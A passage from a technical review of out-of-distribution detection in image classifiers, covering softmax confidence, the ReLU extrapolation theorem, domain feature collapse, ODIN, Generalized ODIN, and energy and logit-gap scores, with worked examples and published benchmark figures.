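| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.7 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 87.7 | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for the overlap on CIFAR-10, but 100 minus 89.3 is 10.7, which also fits the printed mean.)

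Pearce and colleagues conclude that overlap does more damage than extrapolation, contrary to what they consider the common intuition. This is true on average and for the three colour datasets. But on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, extrapolation and aleatoric uncertainty do more than six times as much damage as overlap. A different choice of datasets could therefore have reversed the overall conclusion.

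The estimate also assumes that the Gaussian mixture describes the training features accurately. If it doesn't, a better density estimate could recover some of the 7.4 points. Pearce and colleagues tuned the mixture extensively and found that it beat another common density estimate.

The results of Li and colleagues suggest that this caveat matters. They studied detection by distance from the training features in four ImageNet networks, and tried to separate the error caused by overlap from the error caused by features irrelevant to the comparison. To estimate the overlap, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features. Even with unfamiliar examples to learn from, it could not cleanly separate the harder datasets. But restricting the distance score to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, so overlap explained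 only part of the error.

In practice, nobody could make that improvement in advance, because the useful directions depend on the unfamiliar inputs. For one network, the directions that worked best for detecting new object classes worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs. Li and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to recognise OOD inputs at all. Pearce and colleagues explain why it often does so anyway, but the tendency they describe may not hold for a particular input.

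### Near-certainty far from the training data

The best-known theoretical objection to softmax confidence concerns extrapolation. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. They prove that for almost any input $x$, multiplying it by a large enough number $\alpha$ drives the network to near-certainty:

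$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \, p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into finitely many regions, and within each region the logit of class $k$ has the form $v_k \cdot x + a_k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the lead of the top class $k$ over any other class $j$ is

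$$\alpha \,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

The second term is fixed and the first grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the lead grows without limit and the MSP approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes share the same vector $v$ within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature, as ODIN does, only means that $\alpha$ has to be larger to reach the same confidence.

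The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled up forever. Pearce and colleagues reply that a simple check would reject any input outside the allowed range, and that the theorem has little bearing on unfamiliar images within it. They also argue that two-dimensional illustrations, in which confidence keeps rising away from the data, misrepresent deep networks. With only two inputs, there are hardly any features to extract, and the most obvious way to create an outlier is to magnify a training example.

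However, another experiment by Hein and colleagues shows that the problem can also occur within the allowed range. They scaled up images of uniform random noise and found the smallest factor $\alpha$ that gave 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a classifier trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. After they clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values, 98.7% to 99.9% of them, depending on the dataset, still had a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, clipping leaves about seven in eight pixel values at their maximum, so the image is mostly white with darker specks, but a range check would still accept it.

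These images come from a search for high confidence, and Pearce and colleagues limit their claims to inputs that nobody has designed to fool the network. Without such a search, mean confidence on smoothed noise was 46% for the MNIST classifier and 83% for the CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 99% and 95% on familiar images. When Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image, changing every pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, mean confidence rose to 100% on all four datasets they used. The AUROC fell below 4%, which means that an altered noise image almost always received higher confidence than a real image. The MSP therefore provides little protection against someone trying to get an unfamiliar input accepted.

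Hein and colleagues also trained networks explicitly to give low confidence on noise and on the nearby inputs where confidence was highest. For CIFAR-10, the share of clipped images with a confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The network still became almost certain far enough from the data, as the theorem predicts, but the median scaling factor needed to reach that point rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

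### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

Detection can also fail in a more ordinary setting. Many practical classifiers learn from a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Whatever these images have in common is useless for telling the classes apart, so representing it doesn't help the network classify them. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove an extreme version of this. They divide each input into class features and domain features, such as whatever marks an image as an X-ray, and assume that the two are independent. They show that if training keeps only the information needed to predict the labels, the final representation contains no information about the domain.

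A hypothetical example is a model that classifies Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignores that he is purple. Real networks do not compress their inputs this thoroughly, but they can still fail severely at detecting unfamiliar ones. Models trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% against MNIST digits, which no person would mistake for medical images.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, examined the geometry of networks trained on eight such datasets. The final layer of these networks has 2,048 features. On six of the datasets, however, the features varied in only about as many independent directions as there were classes. The paper then bounds how far the MSPs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can differ. The distance between the two distributions of scores is at most

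$$\|W\| \, \varepsilon + 2 \eta \tau$$

Here $\|W\|$ measures how strongly the last layer can amplify its input, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between familiar and unfamiliar features along the directions that separate the classes. The size of the features in all other directions is $\tau$, and $\eta$ is how strongly the last layer responds to them. If an unfamiliar input has features close to familiar ones along the class directions, and the last layer barely responds to the other directions, both terms are small and the scores barely differ. The paper presents the bound as an explanation of why detection fails rather than as a precise estimate.

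At its extreme, this collapse produces tight clusters in evenly spaced directions, the same layout that helped detection in the experiments of Pearce and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because even spacing enlarges the low-confidence region, but unfamiliar inputs fall in that region only if they produce weak or unusual responses along the class directions. In a network trained on one kind of image, they may not.

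Real networks do retain some information about the domain. In 38 of 40 tests on ordinarily trained networks, *Beyond the Class Subspace* found that unfamiliar inputs had larger features outside the class directions, on average, than familiar inputs did. This difference has almost no effect on the MSP because the last layer responds so little to features outside the class directions.

Researchers disagree about whether pre-training prevents the failure. Pearce and colleagues took a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it separately on satellite images, tissue slides, pets, flowers and bean leaves, using the other four sets as unfamiliar inputs each time. The mean AUROC was 99.0% for the MSP and rounded to 100.0% for the density score, which suggests that the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs hardly overlapped. The MSP scored 99.7% on the satellite images and 98.4% on the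 tissue slides.

*Domain Feature Collapse* also fine-tuned an ImageNet network on single-domain datasets but reports a mean FPR95 of 38.9% on images from other domains. The difference in measures cannot explain the gap in results, because an FPR95 of 38.9% means the AUROC is at most about 98.1%. The length of fine-tuning may explain some of it, because *Beyond the Class Subspace* found that the features varied in fewer directions and the FPR95 tended to rise as fine-tuning went on. The two groups also used different datasets and networks, so the cause remains uncertain.

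Leaving the pre-trained network unchanged avoids this collapse, but the network's features are then poor at detecting new classes from the same domain. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, a detector using these features had an FPR95 of 0.9% on images from other domains but 79.7% on new classes from the same domain, because the features had never been adapted to the domain's classes. The paper therefore uses the pre-trained features to reject images from other domains, then the fine-tuned classifier to look for new classes among the rest.

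## How does ODIN separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more widely?

The baseline scores an input using the classifier's unmodified softmax output. In 2017, Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", which adds two steps that don't require retraining. It divides the logits by a large temperature, and it alters the image very slightly to raise its top probability.

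### The algorithm

For an image $x$ and a classifier with $N$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$, ODIN works as follows.

1. Run the image through the network and apply the softmax with temperature $T$. The score $S(x;T)$ is the largest of the resulting probabilities:

$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j/T}}$$

2. Work backwards through the network to find how the logarithm of this score changes with each pixel value. Then move every pixel value by the same small step $\varepsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction raises the score:

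$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

3. Run the altered image $\tilde{x}$ through the network and compute $S(\tilde{x};T)$ with the same temperature.

4. Accept the image as familiar if $S(\tilde{x};T)$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, and flag it otherwise.

The user sets the threshold in the same way as for the baseline. If ODIN accepts an image, it keeps the classifier's label for the original image, so the extra steps don't change any labels. With $T = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, ODIN is the same as the baseline.

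The second step changes each pixel slightly to raise the probability of the classifier's top prediction, so it doesn't require the correct label. This reverses a known way of fooling classifiers, in which an attacker makes similar changes to lower the probability of the correct class.

The extra passes make ODIN slower. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) reports that ODIN took 0.19 seconds per batch of 128 images on a DenseNet, a common type of image network, compared with 0.08 seconds for a detector that needed only one forward pass.

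### Why a high temperature helps

Detection depends on which images score higher than others, and dividing all the logits by the same positive number can change that order even though it never changes an image's predicted class.

To see how, let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of another class $i$. The score is then

$$S(x;T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne \text{top}} e^{-\Delta_i/T}}$$

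Suppose a classifier has three classes, so each image has two gaps. A familiar image has gaps of 4 and 10, and an unfamiliar one has gaps of 5 and 5.

| Image | Gaps | Mean gap | Score at $T=1$ | Score at $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 and 10 | 7 | 0.982 | 0.491 |
| Unfamiliar | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0.987 | 0.452 |

At $T=1$, the unfamiliar image scores higher, which is the wrong order. The score at this temperature depends almost entirely on the runner-up class, because $e^{-4}$ is about 0.018 while $e^{-10}$ is about 0.00005. The familiar image's large gap of 10 therefore barely raises its score. At $T=10$, the corresponding terms are 0.67 and 0.37, so both gaps affect the score and the familiar image scores higher. In this example, any temperature above about 1.5 gives the right order.

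With only two classes, there is a single gap between logits, and the score rises with that gap at every temperature. Changing the temperature alone therefore cannot improve how a two-class model, such as the film-review classifier, ranks inputs. A regression model with one output has no such gap.

Liang and colleagues explain the general effect with a Taylor expansion. When $T$ is large, $e^{-\Delta/T}$ is close to $1 - \Delta/T + \Delta^2/(2T^2)$. Substituting this into the score gives

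$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{N-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

Here $U_1$ is the mean of the gaps and $U_2$ is the mean of their squares. The score rises with the quantity in the large brackets. In the example, $U_1$ is 7 for the familiar image and 5 for the unfamiliar one, and $U_2$ is 58 and 25, respectively. At $T=10$, the bracketed quantity is 4.1 for the familiar image and 3.75 for the unfamiliar one. At $T=1{,}000$, the squared gaps have little effect, and the values are 6.97 and 4.99, respectively.

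Removing the influence of $U_2$ helps because of two patterns that Liang and colleagues measured on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Familiar images tended to have a larger mean gap, which raises their score. But among images with the same mean gap, the familiar ones tended to have larger squared gaps, meaning that their gaps were more uneven, and this lowers their score.

For familiar images, the logits below the highest are plausibly uneven because some classes resemble each other. Liang and colleagues show a photograph of a dog for which the "cat" logit was close to the "dog" logit and the "truck" logit was far below. An unfamiliar image from TinyImageNet also had one high logit, but its other logits were close together. These two hand-picked images only illustrate the explanation, whereas the patterns in $U_1$ and $U_2$ come from whole datasets.

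The benefit of raising the temperature levels off. Liang and colleagues prove that, without the pixel step, the detection error approaches a constant as the temperature rises, and that this constant depends only on the distribution of $U_1$. In their experiments, raising $T$ above 100 made little difference. Using a temperature of 1,000 therefore amounts to dropping the softmax and thresholding the average amount by which the top logit exceeds the others.

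ODIN's scores no longer make sense as probabilities. If a ten-class classifier's top logit is 10 higher than each of the others, its softmax score is 0.9996 at $T=1$ but 0.1009 at $T=1{,}000$. Salehi and colleagues point out that ODIN scores lie close to $1/N$ for $N$ classes, and that the method differs from confidence calibration, which uses a much milder temperature to make probabilities match how often the classifier is right.

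### Why altering the image helps

The second expansion concerns the pixel step. Suppose that raising one pixel value increases the log score at a rate of 2, and raising another decreases it at a rate of 3. ODIN moves the first up by $\varepsilon$ and the second down by $\varepsilon$, which adds about $2\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$. Every pixel contributes a gain, so the total is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute rates, known as the 1-norm of the gradient:

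$$\log S(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\|_1$$

Liang and colleagues found that this norm tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most unfamiliar ones, even when the images had the same score. The same small step therefore raises the scores of familiar images more.

The two expansions fit together. At a large temperature, the log score is a constant plus a multiple of the mean gap $U_1$, so ODIN ranks images approximately by

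$$U_1(x) + \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x U_1(x)\|_1$$

For example, suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have a mean gap of 6, so temperature cannot separate them. If their gradient norms are 1,500 and 500, a step of 0.0014 raises the mean gaps to about 8.1 and 6.7.

This works only for small steps. Liang and colleagues found that detection got worse when $\varepsilon$ was too large, probably because the first-order approximation no longer held. They don't explain why familiar images should have larger gradients, and say this needs to be better understood.

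Salehi and colleagues consider temperature generally the more effective of the two steps, but which step helped more varied across Liang and colleagues' tests. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped scenes from the LSUN dataset, the best pixel step size was zero, so temperature alone lowered the FPR95 from 39.3% to 8.7%. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on Gaussian noise, the best temperature was 1, so the pixel step alone lowered the FPR95 from 95.4% to 0.2%.

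### The 2017 results

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on two types of image network, DenseNets and Wide ResNets. The table gives some of their FPR95 figures in per cent, with familiar images as positives. "Cropped" images are small patches cut from larger photographs, and "shrunken" images are whole photographs reduced to the size of those patches.

| Network | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Baseline | ODIN |
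|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunken | 40.8 | 7.5 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9 | 23.4 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunken | 82.2 | 44.3 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 99.2 | 1.0 |
| DenseNet | 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 72.9 | 22.7 |
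| DenseNet | 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1 | 81.1 |

The best-known result is the drop from 34.7% to 4.3% in the first row. These were large improvements for a method that leaves the network unchanged. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) found that ODIN gave a further improvement on classifiers trained to have low confidence on unfamiliar images.

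In the last two rows, which come from the same network, ODIN cut the acceptance rate for cropped TinyImageNet images by about two thirds but barely helped with new classes from the network's own image collection. The best settings found for those classes were a temperature of 1 and a pixel step of 0.0002, which make ODIN almost identical to the baseline. ODIN also made little difference for a DenseNet trained on all of CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, with 81.8% for the baseline and 81.4% for ODIN.

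Liang and colleagues measured how far apart the datasets were, using a standard statistical distance between sets of images. The distance from the 80 familiar classes was 0.40 for cropped TinyImageNet, about 0.10 for shrunken TinyImageNet and 0.06 for the other 20 classes. They also found that the logits for an apple, a familiar class, looked much like those for a red pepper, an unfamiliar one. Temperature only reweights the gaps between logits, so it can't separate inputs whose gaps are already alike.

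Techapanurak and colleagues noticed that the cropped images distributed with ODIN's code also had a black frame two pixels wide. The frame makes them easier to tell from familiar photographs, so it probably inflated the results. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, removing the frame from the TinyImageNet crops lowered ODIN's AUROC from 98.8% to 96.7% and the baseline's from 94.9% to 93.3%. With CIFAR-100, ODIN's AUROC fell from 94.5% to 88.5%. ODIN still beat the baseline in both cases, so the frame doesn't explain its whole advantage.

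### Tuning on the unfamiliar data

A more serious objection is that Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's settings on images from each unfamiliar dataset they tested it on, and someone deploying a detector usually has no such sample. For each dataset, they set aside 1,000 images and tried ten temperatures, from 1 to 1,000, and 21 step sizes, from 0 to 0.004. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on those images, then tested it on the rest of the dataset.

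Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argue in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that tuning and testing on the same kind of outlier gives optimistic results. They instead use three datasets: the familiar one, one set of outliers for tuning and another for testing. When they tested many detectors this way, including ODIN, accuracy approached chance on larger, more realistic images.

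Liang and colleagues answer the objection in an appendix, where they tune ODIN on one unfamiliar dataset and test it on the others. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven tuning sets led to identical results. Shrunken TinyImageNet images, for example, had an FPR95 of 7.5% with the settings from any of those six. Tuning on the seventh, cropped LSUN, raised the figure to 14.9%, still far below the baseline's 40.7%. They conclude that the choice of tuning data appears unimportant.

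The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Both networks in the appendix were trained on CIFAR-10, and every tuning set contained either noise or similarly processed images of objects or scenes. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best temperature was 1,000 for photographs but 1 for noise.

Techapanurak and colleagues repeated the exercise with a wider range of images, including the house numbers of SVHN and the food photographs of Food-101. Four of their results, as AUROCs in per cent, show how mixed the picture is. The last column averages over the other datasets as tuning sets. (The paper's caption says the rows name the tuning set, but the baseline figures match those reported elsewhere in the paper for each test set.)

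| Network and familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Baseline | ODIN, tuned on the same set | ODIN, tuned on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunken | 92.7 | 97.2 | 96.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4 | 91.6 | 80.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Food-101 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 80.3 |

The first row is consistent with the reply from Liang and colleagues and uses the kind of dataset they tested. In the second, most of ODIN's gain disappears when the tuning images come from elsewhere. In the last row, tuning on the wrong images left ODIN more than nine points worse than the baseline, whose only tunable setting is its threshold.

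The problem affects newer detectors too. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, not including ODIN, and found that changing the tuning set could change which detector performed best. They propose using some of the training classes in place of unfamiliar data. Their method retrains the network without those classes, tunes the detector to distinguish them from the remaining classes, and applies the resulting settings to the original network.

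For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, tuning a three-setting detector on held-out classes gave an AUROC of 86% against CIFAR-100 images, while tuning it on Gaussian noise gave only 72%. However, the CIFAR-10 experiments involved training a separate network for each of 50 choices of held-out classes, which is a lot of work for anyone who chose a detector like ODIN to avoid retraining.

### Generalized ODIN

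Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, remove the need for unfamiliar tuning data in a different way. They start from a probabilistic account of overconfidence. A classifier's output for class $y$ assumes that the input is familiar, and if $d$ stands for "the input is familiar", the rule for conditional probability gives

$$p(y \mid d, x) = \frac{p(y, d \mid x)}{p(d \mid x)}$$

Suppose an input has a 10% chance of being familiar, and a 9% chance of being both familiar and a cat. The classifier's output for "cat" is then 0.09 divided by 0.10, or 90%. This is correct as a conditional probability, but it doesn't show that the input is probably unfamiliar. The numerator, 0.09, would be a much better warning of that.

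Training data contain only familiar inputs, so a network cannot learn the numerator and denominator directly. Hsu and colleagues instead build the division into the last layer and hope that training will use it appropriately. They call this decomposed confidence. The logit for class $i$ becomes

$$z_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}$$

The network computes both parts, an $h_i$ for each class and a single $g$ between 0 and 1, from the final-layer features. In the most robust version, $h_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class $i$. The network trains on the usual cross-entropy loss, but the detection score is the largest $h_i$ and doesn't use $g$.

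The cross-entropy loss falls as the correct class's logit rises further above the others, and the network can widen this gap by either raising $h_i$ for that class or shrinking $g$. Hsu and colleagues argue that raising $h_i$ is easy for typical inputs, while for unusual ones the network relies more on a small $g$. Suppose a typical cat has cosines $h_i$ of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for the three animal classes, and a $g$ of 0.1. Its logits are 9, 1 and 0. An odd input with cosines of 0.45, 0.05 and 0 and a $g$ of 0.05 has the same logits, and so the same MSP. The largest $h_i$ still separates the two inputs, at 0.9 for the cat and 0.45 for the odd input.

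In effect, $g$ is a temperature that the network learns to set for each input. Techapanurak and colleagues independently developed nearly the same design. They multiply the cosines by a learned scale instead of dividing by $g$, and use the largest cosine as the score, without adjusting the input's pixels.

Generalized ODIN keeps the pixel step but chooses its size using only familiar data. Hsu and colleagues try six sizes and pick the one that gives held-out familiar images the highest total score. They reason that a step that raises familiar images' scores a lot should also separate them from unfamiliar ones, although the rule doesn't measure how much the unfamiliar scores rise. They apply the same rule to the original ODIN, with the temperature fixed at 1,000.

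The table shows their DenseNet results converted to FPR95, in per cent. The figures for ODIN tuned on unfamiliar data come from an earlier paper that used the same architecture.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Baseline | ODIN, tuned on unfamiliar data | ODIN, tuned on familiar data | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunken | 52.6 | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
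| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunken | 77.7 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1 | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |

Without unfamiliar data for tuning, the original ODIN lost most of its advantage in three of the four rows. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and cropped TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar one, its AUROC was 88.2%, below the baseline's 92.1%. Generalized ODIN had the lowest error in every row and needed no unfamiliar examples. But it requires a new last layer and retraining, so it cannot be added to an existing classifier as ODIN can. It also slightly lowers accuracy, from 77.0% to 75.9% on CIFAR-100.

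The results support the design more than the probabilistic account behind it. If $g$ behaved like the probability that an input is familiar, it should detect unfamiliar inputs by itself. But in a network trained on CIFAR-100 with the cosine version, $g$ had AUROCs of 36% to 54%, roughly chance or worse, on six sets of real images. The largest $h_i$ scored 91% to 94% on the same images. Stronger regularisation during training improved $g$ considerably, which suggests that overfitting was part of the problem.

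Hsu and colleagues also tested which kinds of shift the method detects. They trained a network on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes of object in several styles. The AUROCs below are in per cent, and neither version of ODIN used unfamiliar data for tuning.

| Unfamiliar images | Baseline | ODIN | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
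| Sketches of the familiar classes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
| Sketches of new classes | 81.8 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
| Quick drawings of the familiar classes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 |

Both versions did better than plain MSP whenever the style changed, but worse when only the classes were new. This matches the earlier failure on the 20 held-out classes of CIFAR-100. If the animal classifier behaved the same way, Generalized ODIN would be better at flagging a sketch of a cat, which the classifier might well label correctly, than a photograph of a horse, which it could not label correctly.

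## Do later scores built on the same outputs beat the baseline?

ODIN needs extra passes through the network, and its settings are hard to tune without unfamiliar data. Several other scores avoid the extra passes by applying a different formula to the same logits or probabilities. They often lower the FPR95, but they improve the AUROC less reliably, and none is best on every network.

### What each score keeps

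A classifier with $K$ classes outputs $K$ logits. The softmax preserves every difference between them, because $z_i - z_j = \log p_i - \log p_j$, and loses only their overall level. The MSP keeps only the largest probability, so it also loses how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, uses all the probabilities. The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. A newer variant called GEN, for "generalized entropy", adds up

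$$\sum_{i} p_i^{\gamma} (1 - p_i)^{\gamma}$$

over the most probable classes. A small $\gamma$ makes the score sensitive to small probabilities. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with probability 0.5 contributes 0.87 to the sum, and a class with probability 0.001 still contributes 0.50. For both entropy and GEN, a low value indicates a familiar input.

The maximum logit, $\max_i z_i$, skips the softmax. It keeps the overall level of the logits but ignores all of them except the largest. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which uses both the level and the other logits:

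$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i/T}$$

A low energy indicates a familiar input. The largest logits dominate the sum, so at $T=1$ the energy is close to minus the maximum logit. The two scores are also linked to the MSP:

$$\log \text{MSP} = E(x) + \max_i z_i$$

Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so Liu and colleagues argue that the two signals partly cancel in the MSP. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph has an MSP of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while an unfamiliar house number has an MSP of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. The energies are much further apart, but both scores put the two images in the right order, and the AUROC depends only on order.

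The logit-gap score, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced in October 2025, is the average amount by which the top logit exceeds the others. With the logits sorted so that $z'_1$ is the largest, it is

$$\frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=2}^{N} (z'_1 - z'_j)$$

With $N = K$, this is the mean gap $U_1$ that determines ODIN's ranking at a high temperature, without the pixel step. The new option is a smaller $N$, which leaves out the lowest logits because they overlap heavily between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. To choose $N$ without real unfamiliar data, the method takes at most 100 familiar inputs and simulates unfamiliar ones by blending the familiar inputs' features and adding noise.

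The paper also proves that the logit gap does at least as well as the MSP when the softmax temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998, so the proof doesn't cover the ordinary MSP, which uses a temperature of 1.

An invented example with 1,000 classes shows how the scores can rank two images differently. A familiar input, a photograph of a dog, has a logit of 10 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for every other class. An unfamiliar image has a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the rest.

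| Score | Familiar dog | Unfamiliar image | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.49 | 0.75 | No |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 2.30 | Yes |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Energy, $T=1$ | −10.72 | −8.29 | Yes |
| Logit gap, all classes | 9.99 | 8.00 | Yes |
| Logit gap, top two | 0 | 8 | No |

The MSP is low for the dog because the two breeds split the probability. Datasets with many classes contain more such near-duplicates, which may be one reason the maximum logit helps more there. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that the maximum logit is often similar to the MSP on CIFAR-10 but can be substantially better on ImageNet.

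### Adding a constant to every logit

The overall level of the logits, which only the energy and the maximum logit use, has no effect on ordinary training. To see why, take a classifier with logits $z_i(x)$ and build a second one by adding the same number $c(x)$ to every logit. This number can differ from input to input. The probabilities don't change:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{z_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

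The cross-entropy loss for an input of class $y$ doesn't change either, because the two added constants cancel:

$$-(z_y + c) + \log \sum_j e^{z_j + c} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The maximum logit, however, rises by $c$, and the energy falls by $c$:

$$-T \log \sum_j e^{(z_j + c)/T} = E(x) - c$$

Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the MSP, entropy, GEN or logit gap. For example, raising the animal photograph's logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 103, 101 and 100 leaves the mean logit gap at 2.5 but lowers the energy from −3.17 to −103.17.

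Suppose $c(x)$ equals the first classifier's energy. The second classifier then has an energy of 0 for every input, so its energy can't be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs, even though both classifiers have the same predictions and training loss. If $c(x)$ is twice the first classifier's energy, the ranking of inputs reverses, and an AUROC of 92% becomes 8%.

Energy scores need not track the density of the training inputs, although Liu and colleagues call them "provably aligned with the density of inputs". Their claim relies on the Gibbs distribution, which turns an energy function into a density proportional to $e^{-E(x)/T}$. Low energy means high density under that distribution by definition, but the cross-entropy loss doesn't make it match the distribution of the training inputs, because classifiers with the same loss can imply completely different densities.

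Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs by raising the logit of the correct class. That often happens, but the loss can fall without it. Suppose three logits start at 0, which gives an energy of −1.10. Training could move them to 2, −1 and −1, with an energy of −2.09, or to 0, −3 and −3, with an energy of −0.09. Both outcomes give the correct class a probability of 0.909, and therefore the same loss, but the first lowers the energy and the second raises it.

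Gradient descent favours the first outcome. The derivatives of the loss are $p_y - 1$ for the correct class's logit and $p_i$ for each other logit, which sum to zero. A step therefore raises the correct logit by as much as it lowers the others combined. For the same reason, plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the last layer's class weight vectors unchanged. If that sum starts near zero, the average logit tends to stay small. Energy can therefore work well in practice because of how the network was trained rather than because of the loss.

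When the logits average zero, the maximum logit is $(K-1)/K$ times the full logit gap, so the two scores rank inputs identically and the average logit adds no information. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that, on real data, the average logit was often similar for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which suggests that it often adds little.

This also explains why a high temperature, which helps ODIN, makes the energy score worse. As $T$ grows, the energy approaches $-T \log K$ minus the average logit, so it depends almost entirely on the part of the output that training does not constrain. Liu and colleagues found that energies separated familiar from unfamiliar images less well at higher temperatures, and they recommend $T = 1$.

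### The 2020 results

Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on a Wide ResNet with six unfamiliar datasets, including textures, house numbers and scenes. These images differ a lot from the training photographs, so the results mostly concern far shifts. The table gives averages in per cent, with familiar images as positives.

| Familiar images | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 51.0 | 90.9 |
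| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 35.7 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 33.0 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 80.4 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 74.6 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 73.6 | 79.6 |

The energy score's best-known result is an 18-point drop in FPR95 on CIFAR-10, but the AUROC rose by only one point, so energy helped mainly around the 95% threshold. For textures, the FPR95 fell from 59.3% to 52.8%, but the AUROC also fell, from 88.5% to 85.2%. Energy must therefore have accepted more of the textures than the MSP did at stricter thresholds.

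The same paper also reports fine-tuning the network with an extra loss that penalises high energies on familiar images and low energies on a large collection of outlier images. Adding a constant to all the logits changes this loss, so the network now has to learn a useful overall level for them. The average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.3%. Most of that improvement probably came from the outlier images, because an earlier method that trained the network to give flatter softmax outputs on them reached 8.5%.

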